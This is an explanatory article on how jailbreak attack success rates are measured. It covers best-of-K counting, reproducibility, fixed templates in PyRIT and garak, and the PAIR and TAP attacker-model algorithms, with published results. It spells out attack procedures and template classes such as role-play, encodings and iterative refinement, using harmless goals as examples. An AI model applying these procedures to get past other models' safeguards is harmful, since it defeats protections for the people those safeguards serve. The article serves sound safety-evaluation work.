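# Fixed and model-generated jailbreak prompts in safety testing: reproducibility, coverage, cost and comparability

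## What a jailbreak success rate measures

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon or defrauding a bank customer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Companies, government institutes and academics test models for this weakness and commonly report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack got past the model's refusals, under some rule for counting attempts.

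The prompts for a jailbreak test come from one of two sources. A tester can use a fixed template, which is a set text or rule that turns a given request into the same attack prompt every time. Or the tester can give the request to a second language model, the attacker model, which writes an attack prompt that may differ from run to run. The choice affects whether anyone can repeat the test, how many weaknesses it finds, what it costs, and whether its scores can be compared with those from earlier years or other laboratories. These effects are hard to judge without knowing what the success rate measures, and testers use that term for several different quantities.

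### From one request to a score

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) built a complete jailbreak test around a harmless word. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, they defined an output as unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple". They then collected 3,552 questions that might elicit the word and set aside 285 for testing.

A seed prompt is the plain request that states an attack's goal, such as a question about which colour red and blue make when mixed. The target model is the model that receives the prompt, in this case Llama-IT, a small Llama model tuned to follow instructions. Llama-IT answered that the colour is purple. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. Here the judge was a search for the forbidden word "purple", so it recorded a success. Over the whole test set, Llama-IT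 avoided the word 11.6% of the time, so the attack success rate (ASR) was 88.4% with no attack applied.

Kim and colleagues next trained the models to avoid the word "purple", and the ASR on plain questions fell to zero. They then used an automated search to find suffixes, strings of characters added to the end of a question, that brought the word back. With these suffixes, the trained models avoided "purple" at most 3.5% of the time. Further training on questions with such suffixes returned the ASR to zero, even for suffixes that were not used in training. When the researchers ran a new search against the retrained Llama-IT, the ASR rose to 91.3%.

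The last two figures come from tests with the same target, questions and judge but different suffixes. One batch of suffixes came from a search on the model's predecessor, and the other from a search on the model itself. A tester who had only the batch from the predecessor would have reported that the problem was solved.

### What the percentage estimates

A judge that only checks for a forbidden word cannot be wrong. Harm is harder to define, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for the general case. It begins with an invented example in which jailbreak T reaches an ASR of 0.65 on a system and jailbreak C reaches 0.40. T did better in the test, but calling it the better attack is also a claim about requests that nobody has tried yet. The two scores then serve as estimates of underlying probabilities, just as survival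 among the patients in a drug trial serves as an estimate for future patients.

Which probability an ASR estimates depends on what Chouldechova and colleagues call a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts:

- a success criterion, *s*, which settles what responses are undesirable for a given request (an ideal ruling, such as an expert's decision on whether a response breaks company policy);
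- a goal distribution, 𝒟, the population of harmful requests that the tester cares about;
- the conditions, 𝒞, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, for instance whether the attacker may query the target while building the attack.

An aggregation rule then combines the judgments of individual responses into one judgment per request. Once all of these choices are fixed, the attack success probability, α, has a definite value, which the test tries to find. The tester can't observe α directly, so they use a judge J in place of *s* and a finite list of seed prompts in place of 𝒟. The ASR is the result of this measurement.

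Even if a target always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a finite prompt list leaves the measured success rate uncertain. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 75 successes on 150 seed prompts, for which the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Commonly used sets hold between 100 and 500 prompts. A longer list would narrow the interval but would not fix a bad criterion for success. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that forbids the word "hibiscus". Such a test can be scored exactly but has no bearing on whether a system is safe.

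### Where the attack text comes from

In the same framework, an attack is a transformation τ that turns a seed prompt P into a new prompt τ(P). An attack method takes a construction model L₀, a set of prompts D₀ and a judge J₀, and returns a set of transformations {τ₁, …, τ_K}. L₀ can be the target itself or a different model, in which case the tester builds the attacks on that model and then uses them on the target. J₀ can be the judge that scores the final test or a separate one used only to build the attack.

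This definition lets us compare very different methods by whether the attack text depends on chance and whether it depends on the target. A fixed template depends on neither, because a given seed prompt always yields the same text, even if someone tuned the template on a model before the test. A rephrasing converter, which asks a language model to reword the seed prompt once, depends on chance but not on the target. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs give different texts. An adaptive attack, such as PAIR or TAP, depends on both. The attacker model revises its prompt based on the target's answer and tries again, so the prompts will usually differ between two targets, and between two tests of the same target.

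Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight methods on the same 50 requests. Three of them illustrate the scale.

| | Fixed template | One-pass rewriting | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | DeepInception, a science-fiction framing | PAP, which rewrites the request with five persuasion techniques | PAIR, three parallel lines of up to three revisions |
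| Text depends on chance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Text depends on the target | No | No | Yes |
| Target responses per seed prompt | 1 | 5 | Up to 9 |

Whether a method's prompts are fixed can depend on how a tester uses it. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the suffix search in the "purple" experiments, has no attacker model and instead uses the target model's internal gradients. The suffix depends on the target model during the search, but once the tester stores it and sends it to other targets, it behaves like a fixed template.

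The scale describes only the attack text, not the target's reply. Most deployed models generate replies partly at random, so a model can refuse a template once and comply with the identical text a minute later. The score for a fixed prompt can therefore vary between tests, and it depends heavily on how many times the tester sends the prompt.

### One attempt or many

Suppose an attack on one seed prompt succeeds with probability *p* at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability

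1 − (1 − p)^K.

A one-shot rate allows one attempt per seed prompt, while a best-of-K rate counts a seed prompt as broken if any of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With K = 392, a request that the target refuses 99 times in 100 has about a 98% chance of being counted as broken.

The number 392 comes from a published comparison. In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, which keeps the seed prompt unchanged and varies the target's sampling settings. They drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and passed it to the judge. This gave an ASR of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat. For GCG, they ran 500 search steps per seed prompt and generated one response with the final suffix, which gave an ASR of 0.31. They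 concluded that their method was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues object that the first figure is close to a best-of-392 rate and the second is a one-shot rate, which is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A fairer comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes generated during its search worked. They propose this comparison without running it, so Generation Exploitation may still be the stronger attack, but the published numbers don't show whether it is.

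A rerun of Generation Exploitation, done to find out where its gains came from, used the original 100 requests and drew 49 responses to each under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). The best-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. These shifts barely changed the average, but they raised the best-of-49 rate because a small chance per try can be enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

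The formula holds for a single request but can be badly misleading when applied to an average. If 100 seed prompts have an average one-shot success rate of 5%, the best-of-10 rate is 40% if every prompt succeeds 5% of the time, but only 5% if five prompts always succeed and the other 95 never do. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern between these extremes in jailbreak data on 159 requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with more attempts. Averaged over all requests, it usually shrank far more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a few requests had minute success probabilities and kept failing for a very large number of attempts.

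A published example shows how large the error can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections, attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, succeeded against that model at rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. From the 4.7% rate, the formula would predict 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Gray Swan, the firm behind that benchmark, now leads with a one-attempt figure in its public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It puts the chance of a break within one attempt on its chemical-weapons test at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. Converting those two figures into best-of-100 rates requires knowing how the successes are spread over the requests.

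With that knowledge, a fairly good conversion is possible. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make *n* attempts at each request, estimate from the spread of successes an exponent *a*, and predict the rate at a larger number N as

1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^a.

From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the best-of-1,000 rate with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Estimating *p* separately for each request and applying the basic formula gave an error of 12.04 points. This second method underestimates the rate because a request with no success in its first 100 attempts gets an estimated *p* of zero, so its predicted success rate stays at zero for any number of attempts.

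The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. In the same study, randomly altering letters and capitals did worse on GPT-4.1-mini than suffixes from a specially trained model when each had one attempt, but better when each had 15. Nguyen and colleagues also saw the ranking reverse on the open model Vicuna 7B. An iterative rewriting attack scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, while the DeepInception template scored 32% with one. When both had at most five responses, the template scored 66% and rewriting 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

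The success rate of a collection of templates is also ambiguous. If ten templates each succeed on a different tenth of the seed prompts, a tester who counts a seed prompt as a success when any template works will report 100%, while one who reports the single best template will report 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found both rules called "Top-1" in the literature.

### Sending the plain request again

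If extra attempts alone raise the success rate, an attack has to beat the same number of attempts with the unmodified request. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each method around 50 attempts per request but giving the unmodified requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, that single attempt succeeded for 31% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to the same model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one response was judged successful for 83% of them. In the earlier study, the best of the 17 methods reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent success may have come from the retries.

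The 83% probably overstates how often the model gave real help. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. A rule that counts any response without a refusal phrase gave an ASR of 100%. The classifier trained by Huang and colleagues, which also produced the 83%, gave 80%. A larger language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave 50%, and an informal count by hand gave about 42%. Some of the responses that passed the looser checks were incoherent text containing words from the request, and a temperature of 2.0 is likely to produce more of them. The argument for a baseline with equal attempts still holds, because all three automated methods gave an ASR of 0% with one attempt per request.

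### Three senses of "reproducible"

People often prefer fixed templates because they are "reproducible", a word with at least three meanings. *What does research reproducibility mean?* (Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis, 2016) found no settled use of the word across the sciences and distinguished methods, results and inferential reproducibility, a division later authors have adopted. The definitions here follow *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*.

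Methods reproducibility means that a study gives enough detail about its procedures and data for others to repeat it exactly. In a jailbreak test, this means that others can send the same prompts. They can do so with a published template, but with an adaptive attack they can do so only if the tester saved every prompt, and resending those prompts does not repeat the search that produced them. Identical prompts may also draw different replies even when the model's settings should rule out chance. Chouldechova and colleagues set Llama 2 to choose the most likely word at every step and still saw occasional differences, possibly because of the number format and the way the software split the model across several processors.

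Results reproducibility means that the same procedure gives a similar score. Whether templates or attacker models achieve this is an open question, since the target's replies vary under both. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Testers need to state in advance how similar the results must be. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates three standards: identical output, a score within a set tolerance, and agreement of repeated runs within a declared statistical interval. An attacker model that samples its words would fail the first standard on nearly every run, so the statistical standard suits it better.

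Inferential reproducibility means that another team, reanalysing the data or repeating the study, reaches the same conclusion. It can fail even when no new model responses are collected. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited an evaluation unrelated to jailbreaks and found that the full ranking of eight model variants did not hold up when the analysis was re-examined, and that other results depended on undocumented choices.

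A study's scores can be reproducible even when its conclusion or its prompts are not. Anyone with the original prompts and settings might rerun the comparison between Generation Exploitation and GCG, get 0.89 and 0.31 again, and still reject the claim that one attack is more effective. An adaptive attack may never produce the same prompt twice and still give steady scores and a conclusion that holds.

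### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of ASRs is meaningful if it has both conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing for the claim being made. A comparison of a best-of-392 rate with a one-shot rate does not meet this condition. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures the probability it stands for.

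A success rate can be invalid because the seed prompts are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activity from Chu and colleagues' set. They found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly would not in two, while the other seven were borderline. Several only asked whether the model could do something forbidden. The rate can also be invalid because the judge misclassifies responses. In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, translating requests into less common languages scored 96.0% when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% under the stricter language-model judge. On Vicuna, 31 of 50 responses only translated the request back into English. A judge may also err more often on one target than on another, which distorts a comparison even if the same judge scores both.

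These conditions matter for claims about success rates, but a team needs only one working attack to show that a safeguard can fail.

Neither condition requires every target to receive the same text. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, which takes one definition but different procedures for English and French. Conversely, they note that if a developer trains a new version of a system on a benchmark's questions, its score no longer measures the same thing as the old version's, even though the questions are unchanged. The success rates of two targets can therefore be comparable even when one adaptive attack gives them different prompts, as long as both targets have the same success criterion, goals, attacker resources and rule for counting attempts, and the judge is accurate on each.

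## How fixed templates work and what they hold constant

Fixed templates make it easy to send every target the same prompts. The tester puts every seed prompt into every template and sends the finished prompts to each target, so twenty seed prompts and ten templates give 200 prompts. A judge then rules on each reply. A fair comparison is possible without identical prompts, but they make it easier because the tester can rule out a change in the attack as the reason for different results.

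Templates come in a few broad classes. A role-play wrapper places the request in a story or assigns the model a character. A structured format disguises the request as another kind of document, such as a form or a configuration file. An encoding rewrites the letters by rule, for instance in Morse code, usually with an instruction to decode them. A target that can't read Morse code can't comply with a request written in it, so a weak model may get a low ASR because it didn't understand the request.

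### PyRIT's converters

PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for attacking AI systems in tests. Its basic unit is the converter, code that takes a prompt and returns a changed version. Microsoft's May 2026 guide, *Converters*, lists 82, of which 63 turn text into other text. Microsoft divides these text converters into those that call a language model and those that don't.

Converters that don't call a model apply a rule. For example, one turns a prompt into Morse code, and another inserts it into a stored jailbreak template. Rephrasing converters send the prompt to a language model with an instruction to translate it, change its tone or tense, or add a persuasion technique, and their output can differ on every run.

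Some of the rules also involve chance, so a template made without a model isn't necessarily fixed. The examples below come from Microsoft's converter reference.

| Converter | What it does | How to get the same text on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | Replaces each character by rule | No action needed |
| ASCII art | Draws the letters with symbols | Name a font, since the default picks one at random |
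| Ask to decode | Adds a request to decode the text | Name a template, since the default picks one at random |
| Math obfuscation | Rewrites each letter as algebra | Supply a seeded random-number generator |
| Template segment | Splits the request at random points to fill the slots of a template | Save the output |
| Tone | Asks a model to change the tone | Save the output |

The algebra converter's code picks random integers unless the tester supplies a generator, although Microsoft describes its output as "deterministic". A tester who wants fixed prompts should therefore run the converter twice and compare the outputs.

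Testers can also chain converters. An example in Microsoft's guide starts with a request for instructions on cutting down a tree. A model rephrases it as a question about the steps for felling a tree, and a rule then puts dashes between the letters. The rule is fixed, but its output changes whenever the model's wording changes, so one model-based step is enough to make the output of the whole chain vary. The order also matters, because with the steps reversed the model would have to rephrase text already full of dashes.

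### garak's probes

garak, an open-source scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, organises its tests into probes. A typical probe holds a list of prompts for one attack technique. garak goes through this list in order and creates a record for each prompt. It sends the prompt to the target, adds the replies to the record and writes the record to a log. Programs called detectors then score the replies.

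In many probes, the technique and the goal come as a pair. garak's *Writing a Probe* also describes a type that applies one technique to many goals, just as templates multiply seed prompts. Its example is a role-play in which the target speaks as a grandmother. The probe combines each goal with various personas, actions and activities, so a short list of goals produces a long list of prompts. NVIDIA's probe list also includes combinations of template classes, such as a role-play about a doctor that has a second version in leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking characters.

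A garak run isn't automatically a fixed-template test. The leetspeak encoding probes choose at random which letters to swap, so their text varies between runs, according to garak's documentation. Add-ons called buffs can paraphrase or translate prompts before garak sends them. Another class of probe bases each new prompt on the target's last answer, which makes it an adaptive attack. According to garak's configuration guide, the default settings leave the random seed blank and set a preferred limit of 256 prompts for probes that adjust how many they send. Two runs of the same probe with different limits may therefore send different sets of prompts. A tester needs to report the settings as well as the probe's name.

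### What stays the same

Once the random choices are settled, a fixed-template test keeps the text and order of the prompts constant. The tester can prove this with a hash, a short string computed from the file that holds the prompts. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, so two laboratories can compare hashes to check that they have the same list, without publishing any attack text.

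The hash should cover the finished prompts, because a hash of the templates alone would stay the same if a converter chose another font or split a request at another point. Even this hash covers only what the tester sends, not the text that the target's software adds before the model reads the prompt.

### What can still change

The target's sampling is the most familiar source of variation, as seen in the repeated plain requests to Llama 2. Garak sends each prompt five times by default, which gives a rough idea of how much the replies vary.

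Chat formatting can change the text a model receives. Software wraps each prompt in a chat template, which adds markers to separate the developer's instructions, the user's message and the reply. Some of these templates insert the current date, so a test repeated a month later sends slightly different text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for jailbreak research, reports that fixing errors in these markers and in how software splits text into tokens raised the ASR by up to 28% on some models. That figure is for GCG, whose suffixes are exact strings of tokens, so such errors probably affect it more than they would a role-play template. The toolbox stores every token that reaches the model, including those the chat template adds, so a later tester can spot a changed date.

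A change to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can have a far larger effect. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used three attack methods to prepare prompts for seven open models, then sent the same prompts under five system prompts that each gave the model a personality trait. They kept the temperature at zero throughout. On Llama 2 7B, the ASR of one attack rose from 2% to 58%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR of another fell from 54% to 2%. Plain harmful requests never succeeded under any of the system prompts, so the personalities had not simply disabled the models' refusals.

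At least one personality gave a higher ASR than the default in 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack. This count is weak evidence, because if the default were just one of six interchangeable settings, one of the other five would still come out highest in about 17 or 18 pairings. The size and irregularity of the swings are more convincing. On Llama 2 7B, the conscientious personality added 56 points to one attack's ASR, 4 points to another's and none to the third's. A tester therefore can't correct for a system prompt by adding or subtracting a standard amount. This matters for garak's scores, because by default the tool supplies a one-line placeholder as the system prompt, while a real product may have pages of instructions.

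The model behind a name can change as well. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 attacks of 16 types on each available version of several OpenAI models, trying to extract a secret key from the system prompt. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% of the time on the January 2024 version. The experiment shows how much a score can change under a single product name, but it doesn't measure the effect of an unannounced update, because the versions had separate labels and the system prompts varied between attempts. In 53 of the 72 security papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed, the description was too vague to identify the exact model. If a provider updates a model without changing its label, even a careful description won't identify it.

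Open models avoid secret updates, but they circulate in many quantized copies, which are compressed by storing the model's weights with fewer bits. Evertz and colleagues tested two suppliers' copies of CodeLlama 7B. Without quantization, the attacks succeeded 18.21% of the time on Ollama's copy and 19.39% on TheBloke's. With four-bit quantization, they succeeded 15.49% of the time on Ollama's copy and 58.16% on TheBloke's.

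Replies can vary even when the model is fixed and the temperature is zero, as Chouldechova and colleagues saw with Llama 2. One cause is that servers often process several prompts in one batch, which can change the replies. In the *AdversariaLLM* tests on Llama 3.1 8B, prompts run in a batch with standard software got the same reply as when run alone only 19% of the time. Code that better handled prompts of unequal length raised the figure to 71%. The verdicts presumably changed less often than the replies, since two different replies can both be refusals. Users of a hosted model usually can't control how the provider batches their prompts with other people's.

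Finally, a test's score depends on its judge. garak's detectors score each reply between 0 and 1, and a reply counts as a successful attack at 0.5 by default. Moving that threshold can change the ASR for the same set of replies. The definition of success also differs between tests that use the same encoding. Some of garak's encoding probes record a success if the target repeats the decoded text, while others test whether it acts on the decoded instruction. PyRIT's encoding test, modelled on garak's, defines success as decoding and repeating the text, according to Microsoft's *pyrit.scenario.garak.Encoding*. A model could do badly on such a test and still refuse every harmful instruction it decodes. Judges can also disagree greatly about the same replies, as they did about the translated requests in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark.

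### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

Identical prompts let a tester compare two targets item by item. Suppose models A and B each give one reply to the same 200 prompts, with these invented results:

| | B complied | B refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complied | 44 | 24 | 68 |
| A refused | 8 | 124 | 132 |
| Total | 52 | 148 | 200 |

The ASR is 34% for A and 26% for B, a gap of 8 percentage points. The models had the same outcome on 168 prompts, so the whole gap comes from the 32 prompts on which they differed. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of these 32 would be equally likely to succeed against A or B. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would then occur about 0.7% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test.

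The tester can also put an interval around the gap. Let *b* be the number of prompts that succeeded only on A, *c* the number that succeeded only on B, and *n* the total. The standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which here comes to 2.8 points. The 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 13.4 points.

Now suppose that each model had faced its own separate set of 200 prompts and produced the same two rates. The standard error would be

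√(0.34 × 0.66/200 + 0.26 × 0.74/200),

or 4.6 points, and the interval would run from −0.9 to 16.9. The tester could no longer rule out that the models were equally vulnerable. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about 540 prompts per model.

Pairing helps because some prompts work on almost any model and others on almost none. With separate sets, one model may happen to get more of the effective prompts. In the invented results, 44 prompts succeeded on both models. If the two models' failures had been unrelated, only about 18 would have, and pairing would not have helped.

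Paired comparison still works when models sample their replies randomly. A model compared with itself would give different outcomes on some prompts, but these would split about evenly in the two directions. With several replies per prompt, the tester can compare the two models' success rates on each prompt and average the differences. Adaptive attacks can also be paired by seed prompt, although some of the disagreements will then come from differences in the attack text.

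A paired test shows which model did better on these prompts, but not why. Model B may be safer in general, or its developer may have trained it on these templates. The second explanation becomes more likely the longer the templates have been public.

### When a repeatable score misleads

McNemar's test treats the 200 prompts as independent. But if they came from combining 20 seed prompts with ten templates, each template appears 20 times. Suppose that 18 of the 24 prompts that succeeded only on A used the same template, and that both models refused the other two prompts with that template. Without those 20 prompts, A would have complied with 50 of the remaining 180 and B with 52, so A would look slightly stronger than B instead of clearly weaker.

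Repeating the full test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same template would produce roughly the same gap each time. Adding seed prompts wouldn't help either, because a thousand seed prompts in ten templates still test only ten wordings. The tester can report each template's score separately, or recalculate the interval by repeatedly drawing whole templates at random instead of single prompts. In this example, the second method would give a much wider interval.

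garak's guidance asks for at least about 30 prompts per probe, "with good variation". Thirty seed prompts in one template would satisfy the number but not the variation. The tool's default summary creates a similar risk, because it gives a group of probes the score of its worst member. This is sensible in a search for weak points, but a comparison of two models' group scores may then depend on a single probe for each.

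Faulty templates also give repeatable scores. garak's documentation lists several encodings that damage the request or fail to hide it. garak's NATO alphabet encoding keeps only letters, so a request that depends on a quantity loses the number. Its Morse encoder drops any character it doesn't recognise, while PyRIT's replaces such characters with an error code. The two tools can therefore send different prompts under the name "Morse". With either tool, a target may fail to help because it never received the full request, and the tester will record that failure as resistance.

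The opposite error occurs with quoted-printable, an email format that leaves ordinary English letters unchanged. An English request in this format therefore reaches the target as readable text. If the target complies, only the surrounding instructions could have made a difference, not the encoding.

These errors recur on every run, so a stable score or a narrow confidence interval is not evidence that they are absent. A tester can catch most of them before the test by decoding each finished prompt and comparing it with its seed prompt.

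## How attacker models write prompts: PAIR, TAP and rephrasing converters

When a target refuses a prompt, an attacker model can write another, whereas a tester using fixed templates records the refusal and moves on to the next one. How much this helps depends on the information the attacker model has about the target. A rephrasing converter gives it only the seed prompt. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) also gives it the target's replies and a judge's scores. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) provides the same feedback but tries several revisions at once and discards the weakest.

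### Rephrasing converters

A rephrasing converter needs a seed prompt, an attacker model and a set of instructions, such as to soften the wording or change the tense. The test has three steps:

1. The converter sends the seed prompt and the instructions to the attacker model.
2. The attacker model returns one reworded prompt.
3. The tester sends that prompt to the target, and the judge rules on the reply.

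The procedure ends there, whether or not the target complied. Since the attacker model never receives a reply, a tester can produce all the prompts before choosing a target.

PyRIT uses a default template if the tester supplies no instructions, according to Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_converter.VariationConverter*. That template shapes every prompt, so a tester who relies on it should record its text or the PyRIT version that contains it.

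Two editions of Microsoft's PyRIT guide show the same converter rewording the same seed prompt about cutting down a tree. Both outputs are requests for the steps, worded "to fell a tree" in one and "for felling a tree" in the other. A difference this small would rarely affect whether a target complies.

Rewording can also change the request itself. In Microsoft's *1. Converters with LLMs*, one converter turns a plain request about the history of the United States into a question about how scholars in the far future will look back on that history. Another softens a request about making an illegal drug into a question about an unnamed chemical compound. A target could answer that question in full without giving the help the seed prompt asked for. The guide recommends using a rule-based converter where possible, because calling a model is much slower.

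### PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). Its inputs are a seed prompt, an attacker model with instructions, a target, a judge, the number N of parallel conversations and a depth K.

1. Start N separate conversations with the attacker model. Each begins with instructions that state the goal and suggest a strategy.
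2. In each conversation, have the attacker model comment on its last attempt and write a new prompt. In the first round there is nothing to comment on.
3. Send the prompt to the target in a fresh chat, so that the target has no memory of earlier attempts.
4. Have the judge score the reply.
5. If the judge records a success, return the prompt and stop.
6. Otherwise, add the prompt, reply and score to the attacker model's conversation and return to step 2, for up to K rounds.

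The output is one successful prompt or none. Chao and colleagues set N to 30 and K to 3, which allows at most 90 queries to the target per seed prompt. They divided the conversations among three strategies: role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority.

PAIR uses many short conversations because successes came most often in the first or second round. When conversations ran past 50 rounds, results got worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. The attacker model writes its first prompt in each conversation before it receives any reply, so up to 30 of the 90 prompts use no feedback from the target. Some of PAIR's success therefore comes from trying many different openings, which a tester could do without feedback.

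The PAIR algorithm also doesn't describe its stopping rule in enough detail. Against the open model Vicuna 13B, PAIR used an average of 10 queries per success. If all 30 conversations sent their first prompt at once and every query counted, the average would be at least 30. Either the conversations ran in smaller groups, or the count ended at the first success. A tester who reruns PAIR has to choose between these methods, and the choice changes the reported number of queries.

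### TAP

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues built TAP on PAIR's framework (*Tree of Attacks*, 2023). TAP keeps its attempts in a tree, where each prompt can have several revisions as children. It takes a seed prompt, an attacker model, a target, an evaluator model, a branching factor *b*, a maximum width *w* and a maximum depth *d*. The evaluator judges replies and checks whether prompts are still on topic.

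1. Start the tree with the seed prompt and an empty history.
2. For each prompt at the end of a branch, have the attacker model write *b* revisions, using the history of that branch.
3. Have the evaluator compare each revision with the seed prompt, and delete those that ask for something else.
4. Send the remaining revisions to the target, and have the evaluator score each reply from 1 to 10.
5. If a reply scores 10, return its prompt and stop.
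6. Otherwise, add each prompt, reply and score to the history of its branch. Keep the *w* highest-scoring branches and return to step 2, until the tree reaches depth *d*.

Like PAIR, TAP outputs one successful prompt or none. With the published settings of *b* = 4, *w* = 10 and *d* = 10, it can send four prompts in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each later round. Mehrotra and colleagues give an upper limit of *w* × *b* × *d*, or 400 queries, but most searches ended far sooner.

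PAIR is the special case of TAP with *b* = 1 and no deletions. To find out which of TAP's additions mattered, Mehrotra and colleagues removed them one at a time in tests against GPT-4 Turbo. Full TAP had an ASR of 84% with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, the ASR fell to 48%, even though they repeated the search 40 times for each seed prompt and counted any success. Without the topic check, the ASR fell to 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries. In that version, off-topic prompts used up queries and could displace on-topic prompts from the ten places in the tree.

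The scoring in step 6 works only if the judge gives graded scores. With a yes-or-no judge, TAP stops at the first yes, so all remaining branches have the same score and the software has to choose among them arbitrarily.

### One goal, three procedures

Suppose that a target refuses to explain how to cut down a tree. The three methods might proceed as follows.

The rephrasing converter turns the request into a more formal question about felling. The target refuses, and the tester records a failure after one query.

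In one PAIR conversation, the attacker model first places the request in a story about a forester. The target refuses, and the judge gives the lowest score. The attacker model writes that fiction did not help, and its next prompt presents the request as a matter of safety. The target describes protective equipment but leaves out the cutting. The attacker model then writes a third prompt that keeps the safety framing and requests the missing part. The target explains how to make the cuts, the judge records a success, and PAIR stops.

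TAP begins with four revisions: a story, a claim of expertise, a safety question and a question about planting trees. The evaluator deletes the last one for straying from the goal. TAP sends the other three to the target, and they score 1, 2 and 5. It keeps all three because the tree has room for ten. The attacker model then writes four revisions of each, and the evaluator deletes two of the 12. The sixth of the remaining ten prompts, a revision of the safety question, gets a full explanation. TAP returns that prompt after nine queries in total, without sending the other four.

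### The original results

The July 2024 revision of Chao and colleagues' paper reports PAIR's ASR on 100 harmful requests, with Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker model. The ASR was 88% on Vicuna 13B, 73% on Gemini Pro, 51% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 48% on GPT-4, 4% on Llama 2 7B Chat, 3% on Claude Instant 1.2 and 0% on Claude 2.1. An appendix reports results on 50 requests from another collection, AdvBench, with Vicuna as the attacker model. On those requests, the ASR ranged from 6% on the two Claude models to 100% on Vicuna.

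Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR and TAP on the same 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Target | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: mean queries | TAP: ASR | TAP: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
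| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| PaLM 2 | 86% | 27.6 | 98% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

These averages include seed prompts on which the attack failed, whereas Chao and colleagues averaged only over successes, so the two papers' query counts are not comparable.

The table also suggests that the two methods had different query limits. PAIR never succeeded on Llama 2 and used an average of exactly 60 queries, which implies a limit of 60. TAP's limit was 400. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged 116.2 queries, nearly double PAIR's limit, so the gap between TAP's 60% success rate and PAIR's 24% partly reflects TAP's higher limit. On the GPT models, TAP did better with fewer queries on average, although it could still use far more than PAIR on the most difficult requests.

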